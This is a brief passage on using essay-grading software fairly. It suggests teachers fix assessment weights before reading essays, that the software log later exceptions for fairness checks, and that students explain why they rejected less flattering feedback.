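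Teachers can avoid this by choosing the weights before they read the essays and using the same weights for the whole class. The software could record any later exceptions so that the school can check whether they benefit some groups of students more than others. Students revising a draft can be freer to choose, but they too may pick the most flattering assessment and ignore the criticism they most need. A teacher could ask them to explain in a sentence or two why they rejected the others.
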